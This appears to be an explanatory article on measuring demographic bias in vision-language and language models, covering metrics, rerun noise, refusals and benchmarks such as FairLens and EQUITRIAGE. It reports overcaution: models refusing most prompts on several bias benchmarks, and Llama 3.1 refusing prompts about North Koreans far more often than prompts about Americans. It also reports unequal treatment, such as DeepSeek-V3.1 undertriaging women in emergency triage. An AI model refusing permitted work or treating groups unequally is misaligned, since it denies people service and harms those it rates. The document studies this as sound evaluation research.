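Some multiple-choice questions supply the evidence for an answer. If a question states that a candidate is qualified for a job and asks whether to invite them to an interview, the sound answer is "Yes". For questions that cannot be answered from a face, such as whether the person is in pain, the sound answer is "Cannot tell". On 14 questions about a person's role or condition, Khazaie and colleagues count every answer except "Cannot tell" as unsupported. On 32 questions, they mark one answer as adverse. A language model judges the free-text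 replies and flags those that show bias based on appearance.

| Model | Sound answers | Unsupported answers | Gap in unsupported answers | Gap in adverse answers | Free text flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 points | 0.4 points | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 13.1% | 11.7 | 2.0 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 | 0.2 | 1.8% |
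| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% | 8.1 | 1.2 | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 30.6% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 | 4.0 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 | 6.2 | 14.6% |

Llama 3.2 Vision has the smallest gap between groups in unsupported answers because it gave such answers about nearly everyone. With two equally large groups, an average rate of 99.0% allows a gap of at most 2 points, with one group at 98% and the other at 100%. Ovis2.5 has a gap ten times as large, although it gave far fewer unsupported answers.

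Publishing the rate for each group beside the gap reveals this problem. Where a question has a correct answer, the analyst should also publish accuracy. Soundness was lowest on the questions where a wrong answer could matter most, averaging 56.5% on healthcare and 60.0% on legal questions, compared with 82.2% on hiring. Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 4.4% on healthcare and 7.0% on legal questions.

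### Small gaps and large ratios

A small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference when the answer is rare. Khazaie and colleagues give four examples from their adverse answers.

| Model and domain | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian, 0.1% | Black, 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
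| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women, 0.8% | Men, 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

In 10,000 answers about each group, InternVL3 would give 80 more adverse answers about Black people than about Asian people, and Llama 3.2 Vision would give 1,180 more about men than about women. As with group shares, the ratio is more useful when an answer is rare but serious.

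Ratios of rare answers are unreliable, however. The evaluation set has 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer, which gives 1,026 answers about Asian faces, so a rate of 0.1% is about one adverse answer. One more adverse answer would cut the ratio from nine to under five, and one fewer would leave it undefined. The hiring ratio for Qwen2.5-VL is much more reliable because it is based on roughly 90 adverse answers about women and 500 about men. Khazaie and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, so readers have to estimate this uncertainty themselves.

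A ratio also depends on which answer the analyst counts. InternVL3 gave a non-adverse answer 99.9% of the time for Asian faces and 99.1% for Black faces, a ratio of only 1.01. Publishing both rates and the number of answers used to calculate them lets readers compute either measure.

### Changes that cancel out

Suppose replacing "As a male" with "As a female" changes the model's answer from positive to negative on 50 of 100 images and from negative to positive on the other 50. Both prompts then produce 50 positive and 50 negative answers, so TVD and IFD are zero even though the model changed its answer on every image.

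As the running example showed, TVD is only a lower bound on the share of images whose answer changes. If the share of images with answers in a given set falls by 20 percentage points, at least 20% of the images must have changed to an answer outside it. TVD is the largest such fall for any set of answers. This bound is a standard result, taught for example in University of Edinburgh lectures.

The tallies sometimes also set an upper limit on how many images changed label. If 95% of images are "normal" under each prompt, at least 90% must be "normal" under both, so at most 10% can have changed. The invented model's tallies set no such limit.

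Analysts should publish the share of images that received different answers under two identity prompts, counting only images judged under both. With five age bands, they can average this share over the ten pairs of bands. This requires showing the model the same images under each identity, as AesBiasBench does. A test that shows different people for each identity has no matching images to compare, unless the researchers edit the face and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

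Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, show how far the two measures can diverge. They asked five language models to assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, using written descriptions based on records from a Boston hospital. Each of 9,346 descriptions had a male and a female version, with the same medical details and a first name to match the gender. Their parity gap is the difference between the shares of women and men that a model put in the two most urgent levels. They also looked at the cases where a model gave the two versions different levels, counted how often it "undertriaged" the woman (gave her too low a priority), and divided that by the count for the man.

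| Model and prompt | Pairs with a changed level | Parity gap | Women undertriaged, relative to men | Agreement with human triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 11.7% | 2.1 points | 1.34 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told to ignore demographics | 11.7% | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.601 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 11.6% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, name, age and gender removed | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.584 |
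| DeepSeek-V3.1, ordinary | 12.0% | 2.4 | 2.15 | 0.535 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, ordinary | 12.7% | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.496 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, ordinary | 43.8% | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.436 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, name, age and gender removed | 63.5% | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.208 |

An instruction to ignore demographics cut Gemini 3 Flash's parity gap from 2.1 to 0.6 points, but the patient's gender and name still changed the level in 11.7% of pairs. The two results differ partly because the 11.7% includes any change of level, while the parity gap reflects only moves across the line between levels 2 and 3. Random variation explains very little of the difference, since only 0.4% of descriptions received a different level when Young and Matthews ran 500 of them twice through Gemini 3 Flash.

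### Changes that happen anyway

Most of Nemotron 3 Super's 43.8% may be noise, even though it looks like the strongest evidence of bias in the table. With name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a description are the same prompt, and the model still gave them different levels 63.5% of the time. The ordinary prompt may produce less noise, since removing the patient's age also makes the task harder. Only rerunning the ordinary prompt could show how much of the 43.8% comes from gender.

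In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models changed their answers when an identical prompt was rerun. They gave each model the same 16 invented medical cases up to ten times and recorded six yes/no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs disagreed on 2.5% of decisions for the steadiest model and 23.7% for the least steady. Within one model, the rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, which the prompt did not define. Young and Matthews treat a change rate below 5% as random variation, but rerun rates differ too much between models for one fixed threshold to suit them all.

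Bellibatlu and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This removed all disagreement in three of four models that they ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached through an online service. An analyst therefore has to measure the rerun rate on the system and settings used in the bias test.

Even with a rerun rate, the share of changed answers is a blunt measure for a noisy model. If p and q are the model's answer probabilities for one image under two prompts, and the runs are independent, then

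expected share changed = average rerun rate + ½ Σₖ [p(k) − q(k)]²

where the average is over the two prompts. For a yes/no answer, the last term is the square of the change in probability, which is the form Bellibatlu and colleagues derive. A shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the expected share of changes. A rate no higher than the rerun rate is therefore not evidence that the model ignores identity.

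Suppose the invented model ignored the images and drew every answer at random, with probabilities of 50/30/20 "as a male" and 30/30/40 "as a female". Two male runs would disagree on 62% of images, two female runs on 66%, and a male and a female run on 68%. Changing the gender would raise disagreement only 4 points above the same-gender average of 64%, although the TVD is 0.20. TVD detects the effect of gender better here, while the share of changed answers detects it better when a model answers consistently across repeated runs and its changes between genders cancel out in the totals.

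Published change rates are hard to compare without rerun rates. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that swapping demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions, and it cites rates of 5.4% to 13% for 18 models that assessed customer-service calls. The gap could come from differences in the tasks, the models' bias or their randomness. *Belief-Sim* (2026) adds that a changed answer does not always come from a stereotype, and that a low change rate does not guarantee fairness.

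### Direction and order

Like TVD, the share of changed answers doesn't show the direction of the change. DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 changed their triage level in about 12% of pairs under the ordinary prompt. When DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its level, it undertriaged the woman more than twice as often as the man. Mistral Small 3.2 undertriaged the man slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

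The simplest way to show the direction of a bias is to report a signed gap for each answer, the female share minus the male share. For the invented model, the gaps are −20 points for "positive", 0 for "normal" and +20 for "negative". The gaps for any model add up to zero. In the FairLens examples above, both Qwen models gave more adverse answers about men, which might surprise a reader who expected discrimination against women in hiring.

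For ordered answers, the Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers move. If "negative", "normal" and "positive" are one step apart, the calculation is

W = |gap in "negative"| + |gap in "negative" or "normal"|

In the table below, every row has the same male distribution, 50/30/20, and a different female distribution. The last column uses scores of −1, 0 and +1 for the three answers.

| Answers "as a female" | Signed gaps in points | TVD | Wasserstein distance | Change in mean score |
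|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 (the running example) | −20, 0, +20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 70/30/0 (the reverse) | +20, 0, −20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 30/50/20 (positive to normal) | −20, +20, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 60/10/30 (fewer middling answers) | +10, −20, +10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the running example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.40 steps per image, because 20 answers in 100 have to move two steps each. When the same number of answers moves only from positive to normal, the distance is half as large. The distance has no sign, so it is useful to report the change in the mean score as well. But the mean doesn't show the difference in the last row, where the female prompt produces more answers at both ends of the scale.

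Both ordered measures assume equal steps, which an analyst can accept for three ratings. They make no sense for the eight emotions in AesBiasBench's empathy task, because "awe", "fear" and "amusement" have no agreed order. For that task, it is better to add signed gaps for each emotion.

Li and colleagues argue that their scores can guide efforts to reduce bias, because developers who know the direction and size of a bias can target the right groups. For example, they suggest adding training images to correct a model that links fear with women. But the direction in that example comes from the group shares, not from IFD or NRD, so the shares are worth publishing too.

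The format of a test's questions can affect the score as much as the groups being compared. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, retested this reversal and found that none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. Testers should therefore vary the order of candidates and answer options, and publish the exact prompts.

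### Refusals

An analyst can drop refusals or count them as another answer category. Suppose the model refuses to answer for 40 of 100 images "as a female" and none "as a male", and its remaining answers split 50/30/20 percent for both. Dropping the refusals gives a TVD of zero. Counting them as a fourth category changes the female distribution to 30/18/12/40 and gives a TVD of 0.40, the same as the gap in refusal rates.

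Counting refusals as a category can also hide a difference. If the model refuses 80% of images under both prompts, a TVD of 0.20 among the remaining answers falls to 0.04 when refusals are included. Neither including nor excluding refusals works in every case, so an analyst needs both the refusal rate for each identity and the distance between the answers the model did give.

The table gives the full refusal rates that Hirota and colleagues found on four earlier benchmarks, including those for three open models.

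| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma 3 27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 90% | 86% | 71% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 35% | 41% | 61% |

A refusal rate of 98% leaves about six usable answers out of 300 prompts, far too few to compare groups. Refusals were common among the open models as well as the closed ones. The refusal rates combine all groups, so they don't show whether the models refused more often for some groups than for others.

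Hirota and colleagues count "Unsure" as a refusal because it gives them nothing to compare. FairLens treats "Cannot tell" as the correct answer to many of its questions. So the same behavior can count as missing data in one benchmark and as a correct answer in another. AesBiasBench offers no such option, so a model can decline only by giving an answer that isn't on the list, and IFD excludes those answers.

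In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found that one of three small language models refused prompts about North Koreans more often than prompts about Americans. The prompts described people with various mental health conditions and asked, for example, how the model would feel about renting a room to such a person. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts instead asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused.

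Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, which hides differences in how often a model refuses for each group. Kashif and colleagues ran seven automatic bias detectors on all the replies, including refusals. One detector, a list of biased words, found almost nothing in a polite refusal, so including refusals made the replies for the group that Llama refused more often look less biased. The ratio of the North Korean score to the American one fell from 2.16 to 1.95. Scores from two language models used as judges showed the same pattern. Another word list did rate North Koreans as worse treated once refusals were included, but only because it lists "can" as a hurtful word, so it matched "I can't".

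Each detector evaluates one reply at a time, so even a perfect one could not detect that a model refuses one group more often. Counting refusals by group is easier, but the result depends on how the refusals are found. In the test about actions, a search that matched only straight apostrophes missed 20 refusals and lowered the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. The evidence also comes from only one model that refused, Llama, and its refusals may have been a response to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself.

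Some replies fall between an answer and a refusal. In the first test, 28 of 160 scored replies about Americans opened with a disclaimer that the model is an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for such replies. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) already report refusal, partial refusal and compliance rates for each group, and find differences by gender, religion and nationality.

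Dropping missing answers can exaggerate a gap as well as hide one. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It labeled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. An older tool, pyethnicity, labeled all of the same voters, and 90.0% of its labels were correct. Claude disproportionately left older Black voters unlabeled. Partly for that reason, its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Pipal and colleagues therefore report the share of people a tool labels alongside its accuracy.

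### Models that fail at the task

A model that gives every photograph the same rating has an IFD of zero. A model that picks ratings at random also has an IFD close to zero, differing only by chance. Neither model's ratings depend on what is in the photographs, so a low score is not evidence of how either would treat people if it could do the task.

If a model guesses at random on a share of the questions, the accuracy gap between groups shrinks by that same share. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option exam questions correctly for men and 76% for women. If it guessed on three-quarters of the questions, its accuracy would fall to 38.75% for men and 37.75% for women, and the gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 1. This is why Hirota and colleagues left the LLaVA-1.6 models out of their exam task.

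Gemini 3 Flash is a more extreme case in Young and Matthews's results. With step-by-step reasoning, its parity gap fell from 2.1 points to 0.2, and it undertriaged women and men equally often. On those measures it was the fairest version apart from the one without demographics. But its agreement with the levels hospital staff assigned was 0.006, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Nemotron 3 Super's agreement also fell to about zero with this prompt. A fault in how the software read levels from long replies could have contributed, in which case the small gap would reflect the software rather than the model.

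Analysts can detect such cases by reporting each group's accuracy alongside the accuracy of random guessing. For judgments of taste, which have no correct answer, they can use agreement with human ratings instead. They should also check that the answers vary from image to image, since a model that always answers "normal" may agree with people fairly often if most photographs are ordinary.

### What a single score is still good for

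A single score lets developers sort dozens of models, but only by the aspect of bias it measures. Models rank differently on other aspects. In FairLens, for example, Ovis2.5 gives sound answers most often, GPT-5.2 has the smallest gap in adverse answers, and Llama 3.2 Vision has the smallest gap in unsupported ones. A buyer should choose the measure that fits the intended use before looking at the results.

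A score is more reliable when developers use it to track one system over time. Hirota and colleagues recommend running bias tests before release, on tasks that match the intended use, and continuing afterward to catch new problems. If the prompts, images and settings stay the same, most of the scale problems of comparing different tests disappear, and a jump in the score is a reason to investigate. Developers also need to track refusals, because an update that makes a model refuse more often changes which answers enter the score.

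A score well above its chance level and rerun rate justifies a closer look, even if the difference turns out to be legitimate, but a low score doesn't show that a model is unbiased. Young and Matthews had set 5 points as the limit for an acceptable parity gap, and all five models passed under the ordinary prompt, including DeepSeek-V3.1, whose changed answers went against women by more than two to one. They had also planned to judge remedies by the parity gap, but after a pilot with two models that already passed, they switched to the share of changed answers and the direction of the changes.

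A benchmark can keep its headline score and avoid most of these problems by publishing a few more figures with it:

- how many times each identity received each answer, with refusals and replies outside the list as separate rows, and the same counts for the no-identity prompt;
- accuracy or agreement with human ratings for each identity, next to the level that guessing would reach;
- the signed gap for each answer, in points and as a ratio, plus a Wasserstein distance if the answers have an order;
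- the share of images whose answer changed, split by direction, next to the share that changed when the testers ran the same prompt twice;
- the exact prompts, the order of the answer options, the model version and sampling settings, and the rule for handling refusals.
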